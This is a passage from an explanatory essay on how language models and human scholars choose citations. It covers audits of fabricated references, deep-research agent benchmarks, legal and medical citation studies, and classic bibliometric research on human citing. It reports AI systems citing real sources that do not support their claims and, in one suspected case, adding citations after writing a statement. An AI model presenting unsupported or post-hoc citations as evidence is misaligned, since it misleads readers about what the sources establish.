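The models were better at finding the right document than the right passage, which is the difference between finding a relevant source and finding support for a claim. ASQA is an easy case because it averages fewer than two documents per question. On biomedical questions with five documents each, repairing the quotations raised Qwen's passage score from 6.2 to 24.2 but lowered the score of Google's Gemma from 28.8 to 20.9.

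Yeginbergen and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate from 1 to 5 how well each quotation supported its claim and how relevant it was. Average support was high for all three strategies, and average relevance was slightly lower. The repaired quotations scored best. Support can be high even when the passage score is low, because a model can quote a passage that human annotators did not choose and write a claim to match it.

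Yeginbergen and colleagues conclude that the passage with the highest similarity score is not always the most faithful evidence. This is surely right, as the blood-pressure example showed, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. The method that searched for similar sentences chose the right passage most often on ASQA. They infer from its low score in the last column that its evidence was less faithful, but that score also measures similarity. They also warn that this measure inflates the score of a model that writes the claim and the quotation together, since the two will naturally sound alike.

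The order of the documents is a clearer sign of a surface cue. On the biomedical questions, 81.8% of the citations from prompting alone went to the first two of the five documents, although all five were relevant. Neither of the other strategies reduced this share. Where a search tool lists the most similar passages first, favoring the earlier documents would add to any bias already in the ranking.

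Requiring a quotation can also prevent a system from giving a valid answer. On ASQA, the system with repaired quotations failed to give a valid answer to 41.7% of the questions, and the one with restricted tokens failed on 56.6%. Some documents did not explicitly state the answer, and in those cases a refusal may be better than a loose citation.

### How training shapes the habit

Models learn to add citations partly from examples. According to *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), after ordinary training a bracketed number is little more than a placeholder, only weakly linked to the document it stands for. Developers try to strengthen the link by training on answers with good citations. One method, Front, pairs a cited answer from a strong GPT model with one from a weaker model, then uses direct preference optimisation to make the better answer more probable.

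Yu and colleagues instead give each citation number an embedding, which is the average of the embeddings of all the tokens in its document. When the model is about to cite, it compares its internal state with each of these averages and picks the best match. Here the model does choose a source by closeness, although training adjusts the comparison to favour correct citations. The method improved citation quality by 5.8% on average over Front. However, a single word such as "not" barely changes the average over a whole document, so the method may have trouble telling apart two documents that use the same terms but disagree.

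Rewarding correct answers does not seem to improve citations. Khan and Bhuyan also ran their test on three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None was significantly less affected by the planted words than the original model, and one was slightly more affected on one of the four question sets. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. The agents could not run their own searches, so the test might have missed an improvement that depends on searching.

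The effect of training depends on what the reward measures. If developers reward the mere presence of citations, perhaps because users like to see many, a model can earn the reward with any source. A reward for support, like the one Shao and colleagues used for DR Tulu, directly discourages misaligned citations. But it can't teach causal faithfulness, because the model earns just as much for a source it found after settling on the claim, as long as the source agrees with it. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test in training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words.

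Training may also influence which sentences get a citation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people and eleven models which sentence in each pair of Wikipedia sentences should have a citation. Wikipedia editors had tagged some of the sentences "Citation needed". People chose these 58.7% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B chose them 74.8% of the time, which is 27.4% more often. The 27.4% figure appears in the paper's text as a result for closed models, but the paper's table lists it for Llama, whose weights are public. The highest figure for a closed model was 19.5% more often than people, for Claude Sonnet 4.

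Ando and Harada think that the models learned this preference from the many tagged sentences in their training data. That is plausible, but experienced editors added most of the tags, so the models' choices may be closer to the editors' judgement than the participants' choices were. Because only one person judged each pair, the study doesn't show how often two people would agree, which makes it hard to say whether the best model's 62.7% agreement with the participants is poor.

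The models also chose sentences with numbers or people's names less often than the participants did. Mistral Small chose sentences with numbers 48.0% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the participants, though GPT-5 almost matched the participants' rate. Direct preference optimisation on about half of the participants' choices raised agreement with them by 11.8% for the smallest Llama model and 9.7% for Mistral Large, but lowered it slightly for Llama 70B.

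## How often real works are cited for claims they do not support

Experiments with planted words and altered dates show how a citation can go wrong, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The largest counts of bad references come from audits of published papers, which check only whether the cited work exists.

### What the largest audits count

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles. Software searched two scholarly databases for a title similar to the one in each reference, which settled 95.1% of cases. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, and a Google Scholar search settled most of the remaining cases.

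Some references have always failed this kind of test, because databases have gaps and software misreads titles. The researchers therefore used the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which serves the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trend held until December, the four collections added an estimated 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. The estimate can't be used to identify any single reference as fake.

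Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the other large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Many biomedical references include an identifier number for one record in the PubMed database. The team compared each record with the details in the citing paper. If the two disagreed, the team searched four databases for the work. They counted it as a "reference error" if they found it under another identifier and as a fabrication if they couldn't find it at all.

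The team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. About one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 had at least one, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The two audits found very different rates of fabricated references in the same library. In the Lancet audit, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, a twentieth of the other audit's 0.27%. Much of the gap is probably due to references without identifiers. The Lancet team excluded these, which made up 23% of references, as HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) notes, and an invented paper is presumably less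 likely to have an identifier. The team also estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, but it did not estimate how many fabrications it missed.

A misaligned citation passes both audits. If the survey of librarians in the library example were a real paper, its title would be in the databases and its identifier would lead to the right record. Neither program compares the survey with the sentence that cites it. The Lancet letter opens by noting that each reference implies that a source exists "and supports the claims being made" (reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, 2026), but the audit tests only whether the source exists.

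*LLM hallucinations in the wild* calls citing real works for claims they don't make the "more prevalent" problem. That may well be right, but the paper's audit doesn't measure it. Judging by their titles, the four works cited for this claim are about detecting or explaining errors, not how common they are in print.

### Irrelevant references, suspect papers and court filings

The Nature analysis that Naddaf and Quill report came closer to measuring this, because its software also flags references to irrelevant work. Grounded AI ran its Veracity tool on more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers and gave each a risk score. Nature's news team then checked the 100 riskiest by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference did not seem to match any real publication. In another 22, the references were to real publications, and 13 remained unclear. Applying the rate of 65 in 4,000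 to the roughly seven million publications from that year gives the estimate that more than 110,000 contain invalid references.

The feature gives no number for irrelevant references. The risk score would have been a poor measure of them anyway, since it was built to find bibliographic errors that AI tends to produce, such as mismatched titles. A paper full of correct references to unhelpful works could have received a low risk score. The publisher Frontiers told Nature that around 5% of its manuscripts show potential reference problems, but this figure combines irrelevant, retracted and invented works, and includes false alarms. Even a perfect count of irrelevant references would leave out the survey of librarians, because it is on the right subject.

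None of these audits ran the obvious study, which would have people compare citations with their sources in published papers that show signs of AI use and in matched papers that don't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* comes closest. It examines the real references in papers that also contain unmatched ones, since a model probably suggested some of both. These real references tended to be works by more productive and more cited authors than the references in similar papers from the same month and subfield. The comparison doesn't measure whether the works support the sentences that cite them.

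In court, the other side has a reason to read the cited case. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that by October 2026 a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. In 933 of them (42%), someone cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. The same matter can include both fabricated and misrepresented precedents. For example, Damien Charlotin's database of such decisions lists a Pennsylvania case from May 2026 with one fabricated precedent and two misrepresented ones.

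These counts don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. They also include only errors that someone caught. Invented cases are easier to catch than misrepresented ones, so the 42% may understate how common misrepresentation is.

### Legal and medical answers

Between March and May 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial research tools and to GPT-4 without search for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). People with legal expertise judged the answers. Another scorer independently judged 48 of the answers and agreed with the original verdict on 85.4% of them.

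"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted an answer as "misgrounded" if it cited a source for a key point but misinterpreted the source, or if the source didn't apply. One example is the correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, cited to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The paper points out that a company could advertise a tool's citations as free of hallucination even if the tool cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, if that only meant linking to real documents.

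Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave what the researchers call hallucinated answers to more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so for a third. These figures, often quoted as 17% to 33%, don't measure how often citations are misaligned. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false or misgrounded, and the scorers judged grounding only in correct answers. Westlaw, for example, credited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* with the opposite of what the Court held. That answer was both false and misaligned, but the scorers counted it as false. The misgrounded group also included citations to overruled cases, which may say exactly what the answer claims.

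The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, so they could often tell why an answer was bad. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's bad answers and faulty reasoning to 28%. For Westlaw the figures were 20% and 61%, so it often had useful documents but misread them. Magesh and colleagues also suspect that Westlaw writes a statement first and adds citations in a second pass, which would be post-rationalisation in a commercial product.

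LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about these rates because the study seems to have tested older versions of the products. Magesh and colleagues also used deliberately hard questions, and they don't present their figures as an estimate for everyday use.

Demir's own experiment covers newer models but a narrower task. It uses passages in which an American court cites an earlier case and sums up its holding, or what that case decided. The summary is missing, and the model has to pick it from five candidates or answer that none fits. In 1,670 of 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case, so that "none" was correct. Six general language models still picked a holding in these passages, at rates from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for the much older GPT-4o-mini.

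These figures don't depend on anyone's opinion, because the right answer comes from the court's own words. They are consistent with the idea that a model picks the closest candidate when the right one is missing. But Demir ran the models with little or no reasoning, and picking from a list is very different from writing a brief. Jev, a specialised model that returns probabilities instead of text, was more cautious. It wrongly picked a holding in only 30% of the altered passages, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was there.

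Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup to test whether the sources chatbots cite support their medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model could retrieve sources.

### Deep-research agents

A deep-research agent searches the web many times, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role in a paper from May 2026. A program paired each sentence with each page it cited. For each pair, the researchers tested whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the subject and whether it supported the facts. People reviewed 50 to 100 of the model's judgements to calibrate it. These are some of the results:

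| Model | Link works | Page is on the subject | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

At least 46% of GPT-5.4's citations and at least 19% of Claude Opus 4.5's are misaligned in the narrow sense, where the page is on the subject but doesn't support the sentence. These minimums come from subtracting the last column from the one before it. Newer models have since replaced both models.

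These error rates may be somewhat too high. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the page may not have been cited to support. The program also judges each page separately, so two pages that each support half of a sentence could both fail. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 research questions stated in the paper, because some models produced a cited report for 83.3% or 16.7% of their questions, and neither percentage is possible with 130 questions.

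Other benchmarks give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark drawn from real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, and their best model scored slightly below 78%. The models, agents and judges all differed, so the lower scores are not evidence of a decline between 2025 and 2026.

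Sometimes the support exists but the citation is in the wrong place. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), researchers split chatbot answers into single claims and compared each with the pages the chatbot had found. The largest group of grounded claims, at 30% to 46%, was supported by the citation attached to the claim. Others were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or by a search result the answer never cited. In both of these cases, a reader who followed the attached link would find no support, although the claim might be sound.

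In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where such errors enter. In their three open-source systems, some agents summarise web pages, others write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator puts the report together. Using 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, the researchers had GPT-5 mini compare sampled sentences with the material each agent had received.

Agents that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, where one agent summarised all the results of a search together, the rate was 62.0%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material didn't fully support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out one of the sources behind a sentence, so the count includes missing citations as well as misaligned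 ones. Most errors seem to occur when a model combines sources rather than when it reads a single one.

### Citations, sentences and answers

Studies report different rates partly because they count different things. Suppose a system writes ten answers of ten sentences each, with two citations per sentence, and 20 of the 200 citations (10%) don't support their sentence. If both citations fail in four sentences and one fails in another twelve, 16% of sentences have at least one bad citation and 4% have no citation that supports them. If those sixteen sentences are spread over eight answers, 80% of answers contain a bad citation. If the four sentences with two bad citations are in four different answers, 40% of answers contain a sentence that neither of its citations supports.

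| Unit | What counts as an error | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | The source doesn't support the sentence | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Sentence | Neither source supports it | 4 of 100 | 4% |
| Sentence | At least one source doesn't support it | 16 of 100 | 16% |
| Answer | At least one sentence has no support | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Answer | At least one citation fails | 8 of 10 | 80% |

An advertisement could therefore truthfully claim that sources support 96% of the system's sentences, even though 80% of its answers contain a bad citation.

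Longer answers do worse on any count per answer. If each sentence has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that an answer of n sentences contains at least one error is

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sentence independently has a 4% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 34% in ten sentences and 56% in twenty. Errors tend to cluster, which lowers these figures, but longer answers are still more likely to contain one. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length gave Westlaw more chances to fail.

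The Lancet audit shows the same effect with fabricated references. Over the whole period, about one in 24,000 checked references was fabricated, but about one in 880 papers contained a fabricated reference.

### Half-supported claims

Judges also have to decide how to treat a source that supports only part of a sentence. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses a strict verifier that splits a claim into separate facts and checks whether the sources directly support each one. Its instructions include a test case in which the claim is that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, but the source gives only the launch date.

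*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a much more lenient rule for citation precision, under which a passage passes if it supports "some key points" of the statement. The source with the launch date would pass. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) judges citations in stages. The first stage accepts any citation to an existing document on the right subject, even if the claim goes further than the document. Overreach is checked at a later stage, so the first stage's pass rate measures relevance rather than support.

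Whether partial support counts as an error can easily affect the error rate more than the choice of model does. If 60 of 100 citations fully support their claims, 25 partly do and 15 don't at all, the error rate is 40% if partial support counts as an error and 15% if it doesn't.

Splitting a claim into facts doesn't solve every case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes an answer that states a 30-day rule and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The provision does set a 30-day deadline for many civil appeals, but the next paragraph allows 60 days when the federal government is a party. The claim is too broad, even though it contains only one fact to check and the source includes that fact. Magesh and colleagues concede that grounding may be a matter of degree.

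People disagree about such cases as well. Hirsch and colleagues had two trained annotators classify the same 50 sentences. The annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third person settled their disagreements, and GPT-5 mini matched the resulting verdicts on 76% of the sentences. An error rate of 30% measured by a model that disagrees with people about a quarter of the time should therefore be given a wide margin of error.

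Model judges can also miss misaligned citations. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real legal citations to point to the wrong case or the wrong page. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions. They accepted the ones they missed because the topic matched. A study that relied on such a judge would undercount misaligned citations.

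### Is fabrication giving way to misalignment?

Many people think search tools are getting rid of invented references but leaving behind real ones that don't support the text. There is some evidence for the first part. In Onweller and colleagues' test, nearly all the links from the leading models worked, whereas GhostCite found that models writing from memory invented about half their references.

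Yet fabricated citations are increasing in published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found no sign of levelling off, and the Lancet audit's rate was still climbing in early 2026. Its researchers estimated that papers are published 100 to 200 days after submission, so those papers mostly reflect the tools of 2025. More people were also using the tools, so the total could rise even if the rate per reference fell. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* suggests that search-equipped assistants may have contributed to the steep rise from mid-2024 by making it easy to generate citations automatically. The models may not have improved steadily either. Demir cites a study in which hallucinated citations did not consistently decline over eight generations of ChatGPT, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

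Misaligned citations can become a larger share of bad references without becoming more common. Suppose that 30 of every 100 references are invented and 20 are misaligned, so misaligned citations make up 40% of the bad references. If better tools cut the invented references to two and change nothing else, that share rises to 91%. Reports that misalignment is becoming the main problem could reflect only a fall in invented references.

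Measuring whether the rate is changing would require putting the same questions to successive models and using the same judge each time. None of the studies here did this over several years. Onweller and colleagues compared some neighbouring versions, and the newer one wasn't reliably better. Support fell from 76.8% to 54.2% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and from 58.8% to 47.7% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but rose from 51.8% to 58.7% between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

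Onweller and colleagues also varied the amount of searching by limiting how many times an agent could use its tools. With a limit of two uses, 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations supported their sentences. With a limit of ten, 45.9% did, and with 150, only 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. At every limit, more than 92% of the links worked and led to pages on the right subject. This is good evidence that more searching doesn't by itself prevent misaligned citations, though it is less clear whether it causes them. The researchers blame information overload, but an agent that can search 150 times probably also attempts more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

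## How human authors choose references

In complaining about models, Rettberg assumes that scholars choose references because their arguments need them. Researchers have been testing that assumption for half a century, and the results don't reflect very well on scholars.

### Reasons for citing

In 1964 Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, asked whether a machine could supply the references that an author had left out of a paper. To show what the machine would have to imitate, he listed fifteen reasons for citing. These include paying homage to pioneers, crediting related work, identifying a method, suggesting background reading, criticising or correcting earlier work, and disputing other people's claims to have been first. Only two, substantiating claims and authenticating data, plainly give readers a reason to believe what the paper says. A reference can therefore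 be proper without supporting any claim. It is misaligned when readers would expect the cited work to support the sentence and the work does not.

Garfield also gave twelve students a published paper that had no references and asked them to supply a bibliography. One student supplied 12 references and another 75, and the average was about 40. Although they all had the whole text, they disagreed widely about how much of it needed a source. Some of the mismatch between GPT-4o's suggestions and real bibliographies probably comes from the same kind of disagreement.

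Henry Small argued in 1978 that a much-cited work becomes a symbol for a concept. An author who mentions the Matthew effect and cites Merton's 1968 paper uses the reference as a label for an idea that other sociologists will recognize at once. Such labels are quick and usually accurate, but an author can use one without opening the paper. They are also easy for a language model to learn, because the name and the concept often appear together.

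### Politeness and persuasion

Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis* reviews several attempts to count how many of its references a paper needs. In 1975 Moravcsik and Murugesan sorted 706 references from 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics. They judged 41% to be perfunctory, meaning that the article did not depend on the cited work, and 14% to be negative. Chubin and Moitra soon did the same for 43 physics articles, using their own categories, and the corresponding figures were 20% and 5%. In 1989 Cano asked engineers to classify the references in their own articles, and they called 26% nonessential and 2% negative.

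A perfunctory reference can still support the claim it is attached to, for example when an author truthfully writes that several groups have worked on a problem and lists them. But the counts show that many human references play little part in the argument.

Nigel Gilbert offered a less innocent explanation, that authors cite to persuade. In a 1977 article that Nicolaisen quotes, Gilbert wrote that authors may cite respected papers to "shine in their reflected glory", including papers that appear to have little to do with the citing paper's subject. His description, written 45 years before ChatGPT, is almost a definition of an orbital citation.

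In a survey by Brooks, twenty-six researchers rated their motives for about 900 references in their own articles. Persuasion was the most common motive and giving credit the least important, which seemed to support Gilbert. But as White later pointed out, the respondents almost certainly took "persuasion" to mean building a case, which is what most readers want references to do.

White split Gilbert's idea into two hypotheses, that authors might drop famous names and that they might distort what the cited works say. The evidence is mostly against name-dropping as the main motive. White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation, and Moed and Garfield found that authors with short reference lists cite proportionally fewer authoritative works. If name-dropping were the main motive, short lists should contain proportionally more of them. But these tests measure fame, so they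 can't show whether the works support the sentences that cite them. Distortion would produce misaligned citations directly, but the studies in Nicolaisen's review that come closest to testing it compare only the subjects of citing and cited works, and their results contradict each other.

Even experts struggle to tell from the text why an author cited a work. Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, re-examines a footnote in which Chubin and Moitra wrote that Price had introduced a distinction and that Gilbert and Woolgar had then "reiterated" it. Gilbert thought this apparently routine credit could be a veiled reproach, because he and Woolgar had drawn the distinction without citing Price at that point. Simons had GPT-5 classify the footnote 30 times, and it consistently chose a neutral category. Given the full texts, the model identified the same clues as Gilbert but more often interpreted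 the footnote as a remark about the history of the idea than as a rebuke. Such disagreement over a single footnote makes the difference between 41% and 20% less surprising.

Human references also do badly by the standard of causal faithfulness, because they are a poor record of what influenced the work. The biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read 15 papers on the history of genetics and estimated that the papers needed at least 719 references to cover the influences they could detect, but they had only 216. People also cite works that had little influence on them. In a survey across six fields in the sciences and humanities, described in Times Higher Education's *Academics cite work ‘they don’t know particularly well’*, respondents said that more than 60% of their citations had at most a minor influence on their work.

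### Copied misprints

Some authors copy references from other people's lists, and a few researchers have detected this by tracing misprints. Broadus traced one from a 1975 sociobiology textbook, which got a word wrong in the title of a 1964 article. Of 148 later papers that cited both the book and the article, 23% gave the same wrong title. So many authors are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently.

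Simkin and Roychowdhury turned this idea into an estimate in 2003. Suppose that 100 faulty references to a paper contain only 21 different misprints. Somebody had to make each misprint first, which accounts for 21 of the references, and the other 79 are repeats. With M faulty references and D different misprints,

share of repeats = 1 − D/M = 1 − 21/100 = 79%

Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that only about a fifth of citing authors had read the paper they cited. Nicolaisen gives their actual result as a copying rate of almost 80%. If authors whose references contain misprints copy about as often as everyone else, only about a fifth of references come from someone who consulted the original.

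A peculiar misprint that appears repeatedly almost has to come from copying, but copying a reference is much weaker evidence that an author didn't read the paper. An author may read a paper carefully and still copy the reference to save typing. Some repeats may come from a database with a wrong page number, and people who let misprints through may be less careful than average. The estimate could also undercount non-readers, since whoever first made a misprint may have made it while copying from a correct list. So the method gives good evidence that copying is common but can't establish how many authors didn't read the papers they cited.

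The 80% doesn't conflict with Broadus's 23% either, because Broadus calculated a share of all the papers that cited both works, while Simkin and Roychowdhury calculated a share of the misprints.

Sharp, in *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills*, describes how the copying happens. You have read paper A and trust it, and it cites paper B for a fact you need, so you copy the reference to B. Sharp admits doing this. The habit has become riskier because a language model may now have invented paper B.

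### Quotation errors in medicine

Medical researchers have compared citing sentences with their sources, which the studies of motives did not do. They call a mismatch a quotation error, even when the sentence only paraphrases. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* reprints a warning to doctors about reference numbers from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*: "those little numbers may be no more than the trappings of credibility".

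In the latest systematic review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies of 32,074 quotations published between 1984 and 2022.

| Kind of error | Studies | Combined rate | 95% confidence interval | Range expected for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
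| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
| Secondary | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

The confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average. The range in the last column shows how much single studies differ, and it is too wide for 16.9% to be taken as the error rate of any particular journal or field. The three kinds of error add up to more than the total because not every study reported all of them.

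In a major error, the source does not agree with the claim at all. In 1985, De Lacey and colleagues found that authors had cited sources for the statement that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, even though those sources did not mention the syndrome. In a minor error, the citing author gets a fact wrong without undermining the claim. One author wrote "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Major errors are clearly misaligned citations, and many minor ones are cases of partial support.

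An author makes a secondary error by citing a review for a finding that the review took from another source. The review may report the finding correctly, which gives readers some reason to believe it, but the citation credits the wrong people and puts readers a step further from the evidence. A count of misaligned citations would leave out many of these errors.

Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in four decades. More prestigious journals had fewer errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.253). In an earlier study, Baethge rated 21% of wrong quotations as highly important to the paper's message and only 5% as negligible.

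Ten years earlier, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, the same two researchers had arrived at a much higher total of 25.4% from 28 studies (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). When they recalculated those studies for the new review, they got 17.0%. The errors were the same, and most of the difference comes from dividing them by the number of quotations instead of the number of references. Authors often cite a reference more than once, on average 1.56 times in the studies that counted, but many studies reported only the number of references. If a study finds 25 errors among 100 references, the rate is 25% per reference. But if authors cited each reference an average of 1.56 times, there were 156 quotations, and the rate per quotation is 16%.

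This correction may go too far. In the 22 studies that needed it, the combined error rate was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the rest. Multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 gives 19.8%, which is close to the rate in the other studies. Many of those 22 studies may have checked only one quotation per reference. If so, the correction adds quotations that nobody examined, and the true rate is nearer one in five. Baethge and Jergas think their figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

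Since a change of denominator can move a rate from 25% to 17%, comparing people and models measured in different studies is nearly worthless. The 16.9% from the medical studies is therefore a poor match for the results for deep-research agents, whose cited pages failed to support the text for between a quarter and three fifths of citations. In the medical studies, human raters examined mostly peer-reviewed articles that editors had already worked on. The agents' reports were raw drafts citing the open web, and another language model judged them. A slip like "42 patients" or a citation to a review counts as an error in one kind of study but might easily pass in the other. For a fair comparison, the same judges would have to check sentences by people and by models against their sources, without knowing who wrote which.

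### How citing builds authority

Individual errors and omissions can add up to a larger problem, as Steven Greenberg showed in 2009. He studied the belief that the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid and are damaged by it. Beta amyloid is a protein known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg mapped 675 citations among 242 papers that addressed the belief.

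Authors tended to pass over papers that weakened or refuted the claim. Many papers with no relevant data of their own repeated it, which made it seem to rest on far more evidence than it did. Some authors presented a hypothesis as established fact, citing an earlier paper that had only suggested it. A reader of the latest paper would see a well-referenced statement and would have to follow the references back several steps to find out how little evidence supported it.

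A misreading of a single paper can also spread. In 2010 a commentary criticised the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a checklist for judging the quality of observational studies, for its arbitrary definitions. The commentary had 1,250 citations by the end of 2016. *Case study in major quotation errors* examined a random sample of 100 papers that cited it. Baethge and Jergas left studies of single papers out of their average because they risked selection bias. Researchers presumably check a paper's citations when they already suspect errors, so such studies illustrate how errors spread but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

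People and models have also failed the same test. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania and described it in two preprints. One of them thanked a colleague at Starfleet Academy and included the statement "this entire paper is made up". As Sharp recounts, chatbots passed on news of the disease, and researchers cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed article, which the journal retracted over their objections.

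### Do people do the same?

These findings can be used to argue against Rettberg. People cite what others in their field cite, what a colleague cited, and what will satisfy a reviewer. Their memories also work by association. A geographer writing about digital time may well think of Kitchin's name before thinking of anything Kitchin wrote. Models learned to cite from texts scholars wrote, so a model that attaches a famous and vaguely relevant paper to a sentence may be imitating them. It may even reproduce particular mistakes, and Baethge and Jergas warn that AI could propagate existing quotation errors. On this view, anyone who calls the model's choice statistical and the scholar's logical is comparing how models actually cite with how scholars ideally would.

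The objection is serious and mostly right, but models do not simply copy human practice. In the experiments on reference lists, they favoured famous works more than people did and criticised less, and imitation alone would not produce those differences. Rettberg's side still has to explain what human authors have that models lack.

In 1975, Chubin and Moitra proposed asking authors why they cited a source. Nicolaisen doubts that this works, because authors are often partly unaware of why they found one source relevant and not another. They may also prefer a flattering explanation. But a reader can check a citation without knowing the motive, by asking which passage supports the sentence. An author who has the source can either point to one or admit that there is none. A model can do this too if the source is in its context window. However, Radu and Rocher argue that models are not authors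 and cannot bear accountability, so researchers who use model-generated text must remain responsible for every claim in it.

A human author has also usually come across the work somewhere. This matters less than it seems to, because they may have seen it only in another paper's reference list. Still, even Sharp's copier has read a sentence in paper A that cites paper B for the fact, which is better evidence than a shared topic. A model may have seen the same sentence in training. The more important difference is that people can usually tell whether they have read a paper or only heard of it, and can read it before they cite it. Models have internal signals of familiarity too, but in the experiments on associated errors, those signals were least useful where a name and a subject often occur together.

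A model can add more bad citations to the literature than a person does, even with a lower error rate, because it helps to write far more papers. To use invented numbers, someone who writes four papers a year with 40 references each, and gets 17% of them wrong, adds 27 bad citations. A model with half that error rate that helps to draft a thousand such papers adds 3,400. If many authors use the same model, the same wrong reference can also turn up in papers by people who have never read each other. Simkin and Roychowdhury could treat a repeated misprint as a sign of copying because independent authors rarely make the same mistake, but authors who share a model are not independent in that way.

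### Finding a source and checking it

Eve thinks the core problem is whether scholars read what they cite, not AI. There is more to read than anyone could finish in a lifetime, so scholars have to choose how to spend their time, and universities reward them for publishing more. Skipping the reading was a familiar shortcut before AI. *Probabilistic Obliteration and Formulaic Fabrication* argues, more harshly, that invented citations are well suited to a university system that treats students' written output as proof of learning.

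Yet Eve would welcome a machine that recommends where to start in an unfamiliar field. Eve currently searches by title, picks a work and follows its bibliography, which is slow in interdisciplinary research. Language models are good at picking up prominent and recurring features, so they should be good at identifying a field's central figures. Eve would use the recommendations only as a list of books and articles to get hold of and read.

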